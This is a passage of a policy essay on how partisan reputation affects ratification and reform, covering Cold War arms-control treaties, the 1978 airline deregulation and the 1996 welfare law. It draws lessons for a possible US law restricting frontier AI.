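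Nunn publicly demanded real growth in defence spending of at least 4 to 5 per cent in return for supporting SALT II, when Carter had asked for 3. Carter refused in July, gave some ground in October and announced about 4 per cent on 12 December 1979. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. Kreps and colleagues quote the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who thinks the treaty would have passed if the Senate had voted in the second half of August. Much of their case depends on that judgement, which is hard to check. In November the Foreign Relations Committee had backed the treaty by only 9–6. Carter, a dove, bargained in the way the model describes, but he didn't get the treaty ratified.

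New START is better evidence, because Obama did get his treaty through the Senate, and because Bush had done the same with a similar treaty seven years earlier. Bush's Moscow Treaty had almost no inspection rules of its own. John Kerry, a Democrat, called it as flimsy a treaty as the Senate had ever considered, but it passed 95–0 because the doves preferred a weak treaty to none. Obama's treaty lowered the limit on deployed warheads to 1,550, though the real cuts were arguably smaller than that suggests, because it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried. He needed at least nine Republican votes, and the Republicans effectively let Jon Kyl of Arizona, a long-standing opponent of arms control, negotiate for them.

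In May 2010 Obama offered $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal over ten years. After Republicans made large gains in the November elections, he raised the figure to about $85 billion. The Republican senator Jon Kyl pulled out anyway. Obama kept the offer open and won the endorsement of another Republican senator, Bob Corker of Tennessee, while secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents published an article in support. The Senate approved the treaty, New START, by 71–26 that December. Obama agreed that the arsenal needed some modernising, so not all of the $85 billion was a concession, but he said at the time that he was going further than he would have chosen.

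The model would imply that Clinton's test ban failed because it lacked an endorser. Kreps and colleagues list the vote but don't examine it. The Senate's Republican leaders held the treaty back for two years, then scheduled a vote in October 1999 at about two weeks' notice, when Clinton didn't have the votes to pass it. The Joint Chiefs supported him, but Richard Lugar, the Republican whom colleagues most associated with arms control, announced that he would vote no, and nearly all the other Republicans also voted no. John F. Kennedy's partial test ban, which Jackson had endorsed, passed 80–19 in 1963.

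Four close case studies and a list of votes are not enough to separate the hawk's advantage from the effect of growing polarisation. Republicans resisted New START more than they had resisted any earlier treaty that passed, but they might have resisted any major achievement of Obama's that year. The cause hardly matters for getting a treaty ratified, because either way a Democratic president has to offer more to win the votes.

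Kreps and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a president could buy sceptical votes in the same way on issues with more money at stake. Few interest groups care about arms control, whereas an issue such as trade has many to satisfy, and those groups also inform Congress, which reduces the president's advantage in knowledge. Both objections apply with some force to frontier AI, because the laboratories and their investors lobby heavily and the laboratories know more about their models than any president does. The role of the trusted sceptic does carry over. Most members of Congress will find the technical case for a restriction about as hard to follow as Chiles found SALT, and they will want to know what somebody like Nunn thinks of it.

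### How voters judge the peacemaker

Senators follow specialists, but voters mostly know a president by his reputation. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, ran experiments to test how much that reputation matters. In April and May 2017, they gave 1,200 American adults, chosen to match the population in sex, age, race and education, a story about a fictional President Richards in 2027. Some respondents read that he was a hawk and others that he was a dove. The researchers varied his party separately, to distinguish the effect of being a hawk from the effect of being a Republican.

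All respondents then read about a tense dispute with China in the Arctic. Half read that Richards had withdrawn American troops and cancelled military exercises, and the other half read that he had left things as they were. Respondents said whether they approved of how he was doing his job before learning that China had responded either with friendship or by taking advantage of the United States. They then said again whether they approved.

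Respondents disliked the conciliatory policy whoever carried it out. Mattes and Weeks report in *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (Good Authority, 2020) that, compared with doing nothing, it raised disapproval of a dove by 35.4 percentage points and of a hawk by 12. The hawk's penalty was therefore about 23 points smaller. The hawk also fared better however China responded. When China took advantage of the policy, respondents penalized both kinds of president, but the dove much more. When China responded with friendship, the dove still lost approval, while the hawk gained it. Mattes and Weeks note that no president gained approval in any other case in the experiment.

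They found two reasons for the gap. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, which is the mechanism in Cukierman and Tommasi's referendum game. Respondents were also more likely to see a hawk who made peace as a moderate. A hawk who makes peace looks reasonable and a dove who does so looks like an extremist, whatever the policy's merits and whether or not either leader knows something the public doesn't.

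Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about voters than any set of historical cases, but the design leaves out much of real politics. Respondents first encountered Richards in the survey, so they had no long-held loyalty or dislike. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace*, expected that many Democratic voters would reject a deal with North Korea simply because Trump had made it. The experiment also started from an unpopular policy. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want guardrails on AI, so a president who proposed a mild one would face less disapproval, whatever his reputation. A hawk's advantage should matter more for a restriction with larger downsides, such as a pause that voters thought would help China.

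### Why Reagan made a deal

Polls and Senate votes show which agreements a hawk could win support for, but hawks often don't want an agreement. In the worked example, a president as hawkish as the endorser, with a g of 3, would sign nothing. Trump met the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un in 2018 and 2019 but did not reach an agreement limiting Kim's weapons. Washington and Moscow signed no major nuclear treaty in the eight years between SALT II and the INF Treaty, most of them under Reagan.

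In *To Agree or Not to Agree* (*International Security*), Goldfien (2025) argues that a leader who makes peace with a rival has to be willing to offer it and able to win support for it at home. Hawks are good at winning support but reluctant to offer peace. Doves are eager to offer it, which makes them less convincing at home. Which weakness matters more depends on whether the leader faces competitive elections. Democratic leaders have to convince voters, which favours hawks. A dovish autocrat doesn't, so he can act on his wish for peace. The officials who could remove him usually know as much about foreign affairs as he does, so they would learn nothing new from a hawk's surprising change of mind.

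The best pairing is therefore a hawk who leads a democracy and a dove who leads an autocracy. Goldfien tests this on Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and on Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt, who made peace in 1979. To avoid circular reasoning, he classifies the leaders by their words and actions before the talks began. Reagan was easy to classify as a hawk. He had attacked détente, the policy of relaxing tension with Moscow, when he ran against President Ford in 1976, and he called it a "one-way street" at his first press conference as president.

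Reagan's reputation helped him with voters. Approval of Carter's Soviet policy had fallen while he sought cooperation, but approval of Reagan's rose when he did the same. His reputation also helped him with Gorbachev, who wanted an agreement that the Senate would approve. Nixon visited Gorbachev in July 1986 and urged him to deal with Reagan rather than wait for someone softer. Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people".

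Gorbachev made most of the concessions. He replaced the veteran foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, chose advisers who favored cooperation and took a practical approach to inspections of Soviet nuclear sites, which had long been a sticking point. Reagan had proposed in 1981, when few people expected Moscow to agree, that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The 1987 treaty went further, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Reagan acted against type by trusting a Soviet leader, but the terms were the ones a hawk would have wanted. The treaty is therefore weak evidence of whether American voters would have accepted a painful concession from him.

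Begin made the more painful concession by giving up the Sinai peninsula, and the Israeli public largely concluded that if even he accepted this, there was no other choice. Sadat ignored the resignations of several foreign ministers. The two cases differ in geography, balance of power and type of dictatorship, so those factors are less likely to explain the result. But both cases have the same pairing and both ended in agreement, so Goldfien can't say how often such pairings fail or how often other pairings succeed. He presents the theory as probabilistic and proposes that researchers go through the full list of international rivalries.

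The lesson about which hawks reach agreements is fairly discouraging. Reagan's reputation was as strong in 1981 as in 1987, but the treaty came when a counterpart appeared who would accept his terms, and neither Reagan nor his voters could do much to bring that about.

### Which treaties lasted, and who ended them

The Republican presidents in the table won every vote, and the Democrats won once in three attempts. Obama didn't submit the 2015 Iran nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

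Arms control agreements depended on convincing a small number of people. In a Pew survey taken shortly before the New START vote, 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. Senators had to be convinced, and when a Democrat was president they took their lead from a handful of specialists. Gorbachev also had to be convinced, and he believed that Reagan could deliver on an agreement.

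Part of enforcing a treaty is holding one's own government to it. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of Nixon's ABM Treaty that would have allowed tests of missile defences in space. Nunn, a hawkish Democrat, led the opposition in the Senate, and Congress used its control of the budget to hold a Republican president's tests to the older reading of a treaty that another Republican had signed. The United States could enforce treaties against Moscow only through inspections and the threat to withdraw. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched the two sides eliminate nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, but when the Obama administration accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, no court could order Russia to stop.

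The record gives only limited support to Schultz's finding that cooperation is more likely to last if a hawk starts it. Nixon's ABM Treaty stood for thirty years and Reagan's INF Treaty for thirty-one, about twice as long as Obama's New START. But George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty lasted less than eight years before New START replaced it, and Kennedy's partial test ban of 1963 is still in force. Schultz's explanation is that a deal is in danger when a dove makes it and a hawkish successor inherits it. The ABM and INF treaties don't fit this, because Republican presidents both made and left them. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, citing the Russian missile. Neither asked the Senate. The Constitution doesn't mention leaving a treaty, so the votes of 88 senators for Nixon's treaty didn't protect it from a later president.

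A Republican president, Reagan, also abandoned Carter's SALT II treaty in 1986. Until then, Washington and Moscow had both kept to its limits without ratifying it. Clinton's test ban never came into force, but the United States conducted no nuclear tests for more than two decades after the Senate rejected it, so a country can keep to a treaty's terms even after its legislature votes the treaty down.

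New START expired on 5 February 2026 after fifteen years, the longest its terms allowed, and both sides share the blame for the lack of a replacement. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but pledged to respect the caps on warheads (Associated Press, 2026). In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for another year while the two governments negotiated. Trump declined and called for a new treaty (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026), which his officials say must include China. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) noted that the expiry left the two largest nuclear powers without any binding limit on their long-range weapons.

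The weapons programme that Obama funded to win the Senate vote on New START is still going. A Democrat who accepts preemption of state AI laws in exchange for a federal licensing duty would run the same risk of making a concession that outlasts the gain. A later president could stop enforcing the duty, while the preemption would stay in force until Congress repealed it.

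## Airline deregulation in 1978

The Airline Deregulation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed in October 1978, ended four decades of federal control over air fares and routes. Almost everyone in Congress supported it. Its best-known champions were Carter and Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, both Democrats, whose party had built the system under Franklin Roosevelt. The Act resembles Nixon's trip to Beijing in that leaders reversed their own party's policy, but Republicans already favoured deregulation. The opposition came from airlines and unions, and it is unclear how having a Democratic sponsor helped overcome it.

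### What the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled

Congress put the airlines under federal control in 1938 to protect an infant industry, and the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) regulated them from 1940. An airline that flew between states needed the board's approval to set fares and to add or drop a route. Sixteen large carriers, known as trunk airlines, held licences at the start. By 1978 ten remained, with about 90 per cent of the market, and the board had never licensed another trunk airline. These figures come from FindLaw's *What Prompted Airline Deregulation 20 Years Ago?* (1998), a memoir by John Barnum, who was acting transport secretary under Gerald Ford.

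The law made it easy for the board to refuse new airlines. An applicant had to prove that the public "required" its service, and because a new airline would nearly always take passengers from one already on the route, the board could conclude that the service was not required. In 1967, World Airways, a charter company, applied to offer low-fare flights between New York and Los Angeles. The board studied the application for six and a half years, then dismissed it because the evidence was out of date.

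The board set fares so that an airline would earn 12 per cent on its investment if it filled 55 per cent of its seats. Suppose a flight with 100 seats must bring in $4,400 to cover its costs and profit. The fare would be $80, because the board assumed 55 passengers. With 80 passengers, the airline could charge $55 and bring in the same amount.

Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were not regulated by the Civil Aeronautics Board, and they operated more like low-fare carriers. *Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977) records a debate over this comparison. Kennedy pointed out that Pacific Southwest, a Californian airline, put 158 seats in a Boeing 727 and filled 60 per cent of them, while American Airlines put 121 seats in the same aircraft and filled 55 per cent. About 95 passengers therefore shared the cost of a Pacific Southwest flight, compared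 with about 67 on American. He also compared fares, which were $32 for the 456 miles from San Diego to San Francisco and $56 for the 399 miles from Boston to Washington. Albert Casey, who ran American, replied that his planes flew longer distances and served food.

The airlines gained less from regulation than one might expect. Since they couldn't compete on price, they competed by flying more often and serving better meals, and the economists George Douglas and James Miller found in 1974 that the extra flights had used up the profits. Airline workers probably did better. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, their unions captured much of what passengers overpaid. Edwin Colodny, the head of Allegheny Airlines, argued that small towns gained too, because busy routes paid for quiet ones, but Kennedy's investigators examined several airlines' books and found no significant subsidy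 of that kind.

### From Ford's proposals to the Act

Ford's staff began working on deregulation in 1974. Kennedy came to it at about the same time, partly by accident. He was taking over a Senate subcommittee on administrative procedure that had no set agenda, and he hired Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, to find one. Breyer recalled in *Interview with Stephen Breyer* (2008) that trucking reform would have saved consumers more, but the Teamsters union would have fought it, and airlines were easier and more glamorous. Kennedy had also noticed that Carter's complaints about too much government were getting a good response on the road.

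The main hearings opened in February 1975, with Barnum as lead witness. The night before, he and Breyer had written both Kennedy's questions and Barnum's answers. Ford approved the appearance himself because he worried about offending Howard Cannon, the Nevada Democrat who ran the Senate's aviation subcommittee and distrusted the idea. A Republican administration was publicly agreeing with Edward Kennedy, and the *New York Times* covered the hearings. When Kennedy took the hearings to Boston, a protester shouted that she had never been able to fly, and he told her that was why he was holding them.

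In October 1975, Ford sent Congress a bill to reform airline regulation. His *Special Message to the Congress Proposing Reform of Airline Industry Regulation* (Ford, 1975) promised that the new system would protect consumers' interests instead of the industry's. Congress didn't pass the bill, and he sent a stronger one a week before he left office in January 1977.

His choice of John Robson as the board's chairman in April 1975 mattered more. That summer a staff study recommended phasing out the board's main powers over three to five years, and Robson slowly persuaded the other members. According to Samuel's *Freedom in the Skies 1979–1989*, witnesses said Cannon's jaw dropped when Robson told Congress that the board unanimously favoured deregulation. Cannon had always trusted the board's common sense, and he later sponsored a bill with Kennedy.

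Carter asked Congress to act within seven weeks of taking office, and he made Alfred Kahn, an economist from Cornell University, chairman of the board. Kahn initially advocated gradualism, but in a letter quoted by Econlib (2009) he admitted that he didn't know how much of this was merely to reassure Congress that he wasn't a madman. Altshuler writes in *The politics of deregulation* that within a year Kahn had decided that nobody could regulate airlines efficiently.

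Kahn let airlines cut fares and fly new routes under the old law. Fares fell while profits rose, because the economy was growing and few new competitors had time to enter. Breyer said politicians thought they had "found nirvana".

The Senate committee rewrote the bill over eighteen sessions and approved it 11–2 (Ascik 1978, *Airline Deregulation*). On the Senate floor in April, George McGovern, the Democrats' presidential candidate in 1972, tried to limit the provision that let airlines add routes automatically to a temporary experiment, and lost 21–72. Kennedy won 69–23 on an amendment that shifted the burden of proof to the board, which would have to approve a new service unless it could show that the service was against the public interest. The Senate then passed the bill 83–9, and the House passed its version 363–8 in September.

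Given those totals, the parties could not have been sharply divided. The Senate had 38 Republicans, and even if all nine opponents and all eight absent senators had been Republicans, 21 of the 38 would still have voted yes.

The last obstacle came from Carter's own party. Cannon and the Democratic chairman of the House transport committee refused to start reconciling the two bills until Carter promised to sign an unrelated bill on aircraft noise. *Airline deregulation and noise meeting* (Moore and Eizenstat, 1978) reports that his budget office and economic advisers wanted him to refuse, while Moore, Eizenstat and the transport secretary advised a compromise. Carter agreed to compromise, and deregulation became law on 24 October. The noise bill died that year, but he signed another in 1980. Carter had to bargain for Senate votes on SALT II because many senators doubted the treaty, whereas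 the chairmen he made concessions to over deregulation had already led the debate in favour of his bill.

The Act let airlines cut fares by up to half without the board's permission and claim one new route a year from 1979 to 1981. It also set a date for the board to close. Samuel says Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat who favoured regulation, added the closing date as a trap, expecting that Congress would never vote to abolish the board. Kahn opposed the clause because he expected the same, but Breyer remembered Levitas simply as the congressman who took up the bill. The board closed at the start of 1985.

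### What a Democratic sponsor added

Breyer thought the Republicans deserved little of the credit. He said they had also come to support deregulation, but "they never did it. We're the ones who did it." He had a point about Congress, where Democrats held large majorities in both chambers throughout, so Ford's bill could not advance unless a Democratic chairman took it up. Kennedy's hearings embarrassed the board and pushed Cannon into holding his own. A Republican senator could have made the same speeches, but would not have chaired a subcommittee and so could not have called the hearings.

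Kennedy also brought allies who rarely worked with Republicans. In the 1960s the consumer movement had campaigned with organised labour for more regulation, and Altshuler describes its move to side with business and conservative groups as difficult. The guest list in *Bill Signing* (Moore, 1978) includes the National Association of Manufacturers and two groups linked to the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. With Nader in favour and most of the big airlines against, opponents could hardly describe the bill as a gift to big business.

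That fits the signalling model fairly well, since Kennedy didn't generally favour deregulation and his support therefore suggested that something was wrong with this particular board. But his position may not have been very unusual for a liberal, because the board was protecting large companies from competition. *The Curious Origins of Airline Deregulation* (Schiller, 2020) traces the movement partly to the left of the 1960s, which distrusted federal agencies. Voters also needed a trustworthy messenger less than the model assumes, because anyone could compare the fare from San Diego with the fare from Boston.

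More surprisingly, the board itself recommended giving up its powers. The recommendation looked credible because the members stood to lose power. Robson later attributed his colleagues' support to persuasion and loyalty, but also to fear of political retribution and a belief among some members that Congress and the airlines "would never let it happen". Those members thought they would lose nothing by making the recommendation, and Cannon took it at face value.

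In *The Politics of Deregulation*, Derthick and Quirk (1985) asked how the scattered interests of passengers had beaten a well-organised industry and its unions. Political scientists had expected the board, the airlines and the congressional committees to protect one another indefinitely. Derthick and Quirk attribute the outcome mainly to ideas. Economists had been criticising the board since 1949, and by the 1970s hardly any of them defended it. When inflation made politicians desperate for remedies, they took the one economists had ready. Some of the board's own staff had come to agree with the economists. One lawyer, told only which airline had won a route, had to invent the reasons, and the board published them unchanged.

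This explains better than party does why Ford and Carter wanted much the same thing. *What caused airline deregulation* contrasts it with the economist George Stigler's theory that regulated companies capture their regulators and use them to keep competitors out. Interests did play a part. United, the largest airline, broke with the other airlines by 1975 because the board had given it almost no new routes for years. Western Airlines followed after Carter took office. Its spokesman said its route awards had dried up while it opposed the bill, "so we changed sides". The pilots' union, which had a lot to lose, had no full-time lobbyist.

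Samuel gives Republicans perhaps half the credit, which seems about right. The reform needed prominent Democrats in Congress more than it needed a Democratic president. If Ford had beaten Carter in 1976, Congress would still have included Kennedy and a converted Cannon, and it would probably have passed some version of the bill.

### Left-wing governments and market reform

American airlines are one case, and Dani Rodrik's 1993 observation about populist reformers rests on a handful of countries in crisis.

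*Does Government Ideology Influence Deregulation of Product Markets?* (Potrafke 2010), however, found that right-wing governments did more to deregulate energy, transport and communications in 21 developed countries between 1980 and 2003. *Does Right or Left Matter?* (Tavares 2004) studied deficit reductions in developed countries. Left-wing governments mostly raised taxes and right-wing ones mostly cut spending, but the reductions lasted longer when a left-wing government cut spending or a right-wing one raised taxes.

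These results conflict less than they seem to. Potrafke measured which parties deregulate in ordinary years, and Cukierman and Tommasi's election model also predicts that the party that favours a moderate change usually makes it. For large changes made under pressure, like Rodrik's examples, the model predicts that the other party will act. Tavares studied what happens afterwards, and his results favour changes made by the party that would normally oppose them. But his evidence comes from budgets, which differ from safety rules, and a government may cut spending against its own beliefs only when the need is so obvious that any successor would keep the cuts.

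### Abolishing a regulator and creating one

Deregulation passed Congress easily in 1978, partly because Kahn had let members see its results before they voted. Supporters of a restriction on frontier AI can't arrange a trial as attractive, because the drawbacks would appear before the benefits. The case for deregulation was also easier to believe, because passengers and senators could check it against the fares people were already paying.

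Unlike airline deregulation, a restriction on AI would need continuing enforcement. Once the board had closed, airlines could go on setting their own fares without any official having to act. A restriction on AI needs inspectors, money and someone willing to act against a powerful company, year after year. Robson and Kahn showed how much a chairman who doesn't believe in a rule can loosen it before Congress changes the law. Barnum adds that the statute, court precedents and the board's own staff limited what either man could do. This is a reason to write an AI law tightly.

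A regulator that believes in its rules can also go wrong. In the early 1970s the board stopped hearing applications for new routes and encouraged airlines to agree to fly fewer planes. Its chairman, Robert Timm, lost his reputation in 1974 when a newspaper reported that he had taken a free trip to the Bahamas with airline executives. An agency that licensed frontier AI could similarly end up protecting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from new competitors, which is roughly what David Sacks accused the lab heads of wanting.

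Airline deregulation has lasted despite attempts to reverse it. Robson, in *Airline Deregulation*, counted a dozen proposals before Congress in 1998, some of which would have brought back substantial regulation. None restored the old controls. Restoring them required getting a new law past everyone who could block it, and there was no agency left for a sympathetic president to revive. A law creating an AI regulator would be just as hard to repeal, but the regulator would be much more vulnerable to neglect, because a hostile president could appoint people who did nothing.

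The Act's concession to small towns has also lasted. Congress promised to subsidise flights to them for ten years so that they would keep their air service, and it later made the subsidy permanent.

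## Welfare reform in 1996

In 1996 Bill Clinton signed a welfare law that a Republican Congress had written and half the House Democrats had voted against. Jimmy Carter, the previous Democratic president, had deregulated the airlines with a Congress his own party controlled. No American case is closer than Clinton's to the position Trump will be in if the Democratic Congress that convenes in January 2027 sends him a bill on frontier AI.

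### What the law replaced

Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) dated from 1935 and paid cash to poor families, most of them headed by single mothers. Each state decided how much to pay and how poor a family had to be to qualify, but it had to pay every family that qualified. The federal government paid between half and about four-fifths of the cost, with no cap on the total, so federal spending rose automatically when a recession made more families eligible.

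The 1996 law replaced AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a fixed grant of about $16.5 billion a year that Congress divides among the states. No family has a legal right to any of it. JURIST's *Welfare Reform signed into law* (2009) explains that states could set their own criteria for who gets help from these block grants. Most families can receive federal aid for no more than five years, though a state may exempt a fifth of its cases. Adults had to start work within two years, and a state would lose part of its grant if it did not have half its families in work or related activities by 2002.

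Block grants also made it more expensive for states to raise benefits. Under AFDC, a state that split costs evenly with the federal government could pay poor families an extra $100 with $50 of its own money. Under a fixed grant, the extra $100 costs the state $100, and a state that cuts benefits by $100 can spend all of it on something else.

### Two vetoes and a third bill

Clinton promised in his 1992 campaign to "end welfare as we know it". The welfare rolls grew 33 per cent between 1989 and 1994, after a recession, according to Rothman (2016), and many voters in both parties thought the system had failed. In 1994 Clinton sent Congress his own plan, which combined work requirements with training and child care, according to the American Presidency Project's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1995). Democrats controlled both chambers, but neither voted on it. Republicans won both chambers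 that November, after their House candidates campaigned on a list of promised bills that included a much harsher welfare law.

The Republicans put their first version inside a budget bill that also cut Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programmes for the elderly and the poor. Clinton vetoed it in December 1995. They then passed welfare reform as a separate bill, by 245–178 in the House and 52–47 in the Senate, far too few votes to override a veto. Clinton vetoed that too, on the evening of 9 January 1996. The next day, one senator complained that he had acted under "the cover of darkness" and now bore "total responsibility" for a failed system (Congressional Record, 1996).

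In *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval Legislation* (Clinton, 1996), President Clinton agreed with time limits, work requirements, tougher child support collection and a rule that mothers under 18 live at home. He objected to $60 billion of cuts, many in programmes that had little to do with work. Seven months later, in *Statement on Signing the Personal Responsibility and Work Opportunity Reconciliation Act* (Clinton, 1996), he compared the new law with the bills he had vetoed.

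| Clinton's terms in January | The law he signed in August |
|---|---|
| Enough child care for parents to work | $4 billion more than in the vetoed bills |
| Guaranteed health coverage for poor families | Medicaid guarantee kept |
| States keep spending their own money | Included |
| Rewards for states that place people in jobs | Included |
| Protection in an economic downturn | A reserve fund that he called insufficient |
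| Fewer changes to food stamps and school lunches | No block grants or spending cap, but food stamp cuts that he called too deep |
| Less harm to legal immigrants | Loss of most federal aid |
| Cuts well below $60 billion | About $54 billion |

The average annual cut didn't shrink, despite the smaller total in the last row, because the $60 billion covered seven years and the $54 billion covered six. Clinton also never asked to restore the old guarantee of cash aid. He had accepted that AFDC would become a block grant, and his vetoes changed other provisions.

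### Why the vetoes improved his terms

A president who vetoes a popular bill shows Congress how bad a bill he is willing to sign. Suppose the Republicans score bills by severity, from 0 for the existing law to 10 for the bill they most want. They think there is a 70 per cent chance that Clinton will sign anything up to 8, and a 30 per cent chance that he will sign nothing above 5. Sending him an 8 is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 to them on average, while a 5 is worth 5 for certain, so they send the 8. If he vetoes it, they conclude that his limit is probably 5 and offer that next.

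A president whose real limit is 8 might still veto the first bill in the hope of a better one. The risk is that Congress may give up and leave him to explain to voters why nothing happened. That would have hurt Clinton badly because he had campaigned on welfare reform, so a veto from him was a costly signal. The example also assumes that Congress would rather have a weaker law than none, which isn't always true in an election year, when a veto can be worth more to the other party than a law.

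In 1996 Republicans disagreed about whether to send Clinton a welfare bill he would sign. Bob Dole, their presidential candidate, stood to gain from a third veto, because he could then have told voters that Clinton had broken his promise three times. Republicans in the House had to defend their seats and wanted something to show for two years in power. In the spring their leaders had tied welfare to a block grant for Medicaid, which Clinton was certain to veto. In July they separated the two, so the welfare bill became law and Dole lost the issue.

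Clinton was also running out of time before the November election. His *Statement on Welfare Reform*, prepared for a radio address on 27 July, still warned against "another extremist bill like the ones I vetoed". His political consultant Dick Morris later wrote that his polling showed a veto would turn a comfortable win into a narrow loss. On 31 July most of the senior advisers who met with Clinton urged him to veto the bill, but that afternoon he announced that he would sign it.

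The House passed the bill 328–101 a few hours later. Republicans voted 230–2 in favour and Democrats split 98–98, while Bernie Sanders, then the only independent in the House, voted no. The next day the Senate passed it 78–21, with every Republican and 25 Democrats in favour. Only about 30 House Democrats had voted for the House's own version two weeks before. Negotiators had softened the bill a little since then, but the president's announcement probably accounts for most of the increase in Democratic support.

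Three senior officials in the health department resigned over the law. Wendell Primus, whose staff had estimated how many children such a bill would push into poverty, left first, and Mary Jo Bane and Peter Edelman followed in September. Edelman argued in *The Atlantic* in 1997 that the people who would have protested loudest if a Republican had signed the law kept quiet because they wanted Clinton re-elected. Econlib gave a similar explanation for the 2008 bank bail-out.

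Clinton's bargaining depended on his wanting a law. He had publicly held his position on welfare since 1992, so he departed from his party's usual position more than from his own. The Republicans could read his terms in a published message and meet most of them. A president who wanted no law could veto bills for two years without giving Congress any reason to offer better ones, and Congress might then start writing bills just to provoke vetoes.

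### What cutting welfare costs a party of the left

Clinton beat Dole in November by 49 per cent to 41. The political scientist Fiona Ross argued in 2000 that left-wing parties can generally cut welfare more safely than right-wing ones. *Modernisieren und Sterben* (Schwander and Manow, 2016) summarises her reasoning as follows. Voters do not suspect the party that built the welfare state of wanting to dismantle it, so they assume it must have good reasons for the cuts. Her argument is Cukierman and Tommasi's referendum game applied to social policy.

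Green-Pedersen, in *The Politics of Justification* (2002), put more weight on what the other parties do. He compared the Netherlands with Denmark and concluded that governments can cut welfare when a consensus among the parties makes the cuts seem justified to voters. The Dutch parties reached a consensus in the mid-1980s because the Christian Democrats were so powerful that other parties needed them to get into office. The Danish parties reached one only after the Social Democrats returned to government in 1993, and Denmark has cut less. In opposition, the Social Democrats had attacked right-wing cuts, but once they made cuts themselves, the right had no reason to object.

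Germany looked like a good test of both ideas. From 2003 Gerhard Schröder, a Social Democratic chancellor, introduced reforms named after Peter Hartz, a personnel manager at Volkswagen. They shortened unemployment insurance, particularly for older workers, moved the long-term unemployed on to a low basic benefit, and penalised people who refused work. Schwander and Manow report that nearly half of West Germans welcomed the reforms at first, and that in 2005, 62 per cent of the Social Democrats' West German voters tended to support them.

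The Social Democrats nevertheless fell from 40.9 per cent of the vote in 1998 to 23 per cent in 2009. Schwander and Manow scored 406 districts by how many reform losers lived there, such as the unemployed, industrial workers and the low-skilled, and compared results across the four elections in that period. In 2002, before the reforms, the Social Democrats did better in the districts with the most future losers than expected from the 1998 pattern. By 2009 they did worse there. Each extra point on the index was associated with a vote share 0.38 percentage points lower for the Social Democrats and 0.78 points higher for the Left, a new party to their left.

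These effects are small beside a fall of 18 points, partly because the method controls for the party's result across each state and so can't detect losses that happened everywhere. In their later article, *Modernize and Die* (Schwander and Manow, 2017), they call the effect on the losers limited and the effect on the party system more permanent. The former East German communists had joined with a group of disillusioned West German trade unionists and Social Democrats to form the Left, which could attack the reforms at every election. Schwander and Manow estimate that only 38 per cent of those who voted Social Democrat in 2005 did so again in 2009, while about 32 per cent stayed at home and 8.5 per cent went to the Left. They conclude that a left-wing party can get away with cuts only as long as no rival for the same voters attacks those cuts.

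The United States had no such rival in 1996. Ralph Nader ran for president to Clinton's left and got less than 1 per cent of the vote. Alexander Haig's remark that the Republican right had "nowhere else to go" on arms control was equally true of Democrats who hated the welfare law. It also mattered who lost out. Hartz's reforms frightened skilled workers who had voted Social Democrat for decades, while Clinton's law fell on poor mothers, who vote less and who much of the public thought should be working.

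Studies comparing many countries have reached conflicting results. Gijs Schumacher, Barbara Vis and Kees van Kersbergen studied governing parties in 14 countries between 1970 and 2002, excluding the United States because it has a presidential system. They found that most parties with a reputation for protecting welfare lost votes after cutting it, while most other parties did not. Some of the lost votes went to pro-welfare opposition parties. This is nearly the reverse of Ross's prediction, since it suggests that a party's pro-welfare reputation makes voters feel betrayed by cuts instead of reassured.

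Horn (2021), in *The asymmetric long-term electoral consequences of unpopular reforms*, extended the test beyond the next election. He took 196 governments in 18 countries, including the United States, and compared the vote that brought each one to power with its parties' average vote two and three elections later. For each standard deviation by which a left-wing government cut the generosity of unemployment insurance, it lost a further 2.4 percentage points of the vote in the long run. Right-wing governments lost nothing on average, and gained if they left a growing economy behind. Left-wing governments did not gain from growth in this way. Horn also cites German polls in which 42 per cent named the Social Democrats as the most competent party on social justice in July 1999 and 31 per cent did so ten years later.

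Ahrens and Bandau (2023), in *The electoral consequences of welfare state changes*, found that these changes had almost no effect on governing parties' votes. They followed 484 governing parties in 20 European countries from 1970 to 2019 and measured each party's result separately, whereas earlier researchers had usually added up the votes of a whole coalition. They measured welfare changes using social spending, the generosity of benefits and, for five countries, the laws themselves. They then looked for effects where earlier research had led them to expect some, such as after cuts by a left-wing party or cuts just before an election. The estimates were mostly small, with some positive and others negative.

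Ahrens and Bandau looked only at the next election, so their findings don't contradict Horn's long-run result, and they accept that unusually harsh cuts could still lose a government many votes. Parties may also avoid the cuts that would hurt them most, which would make the loss of votes look smaller than it is. The studies suggest that ordinary cuts lose a party few votes at the next election, but that a big reform can lose it many if angry voters have a rival party to turn to. None of them gives much support to the idea that a party gains votes by acting against its reputation.

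If a Republican president restricted AI, the angry group would be companies and investors, who have few votes but a lot of money. Trump can't run again, so they would have to punish Republicans in Congress, most likely by funding primary challengers.

### The law since 1996

Republicans passed the welfare bill through budget reconciliation, which protects a bill from a filibuster, but with 78 senators in favour they didn't need that protection. A bill on AI testing probably wouldn't qualify for reconciliation.

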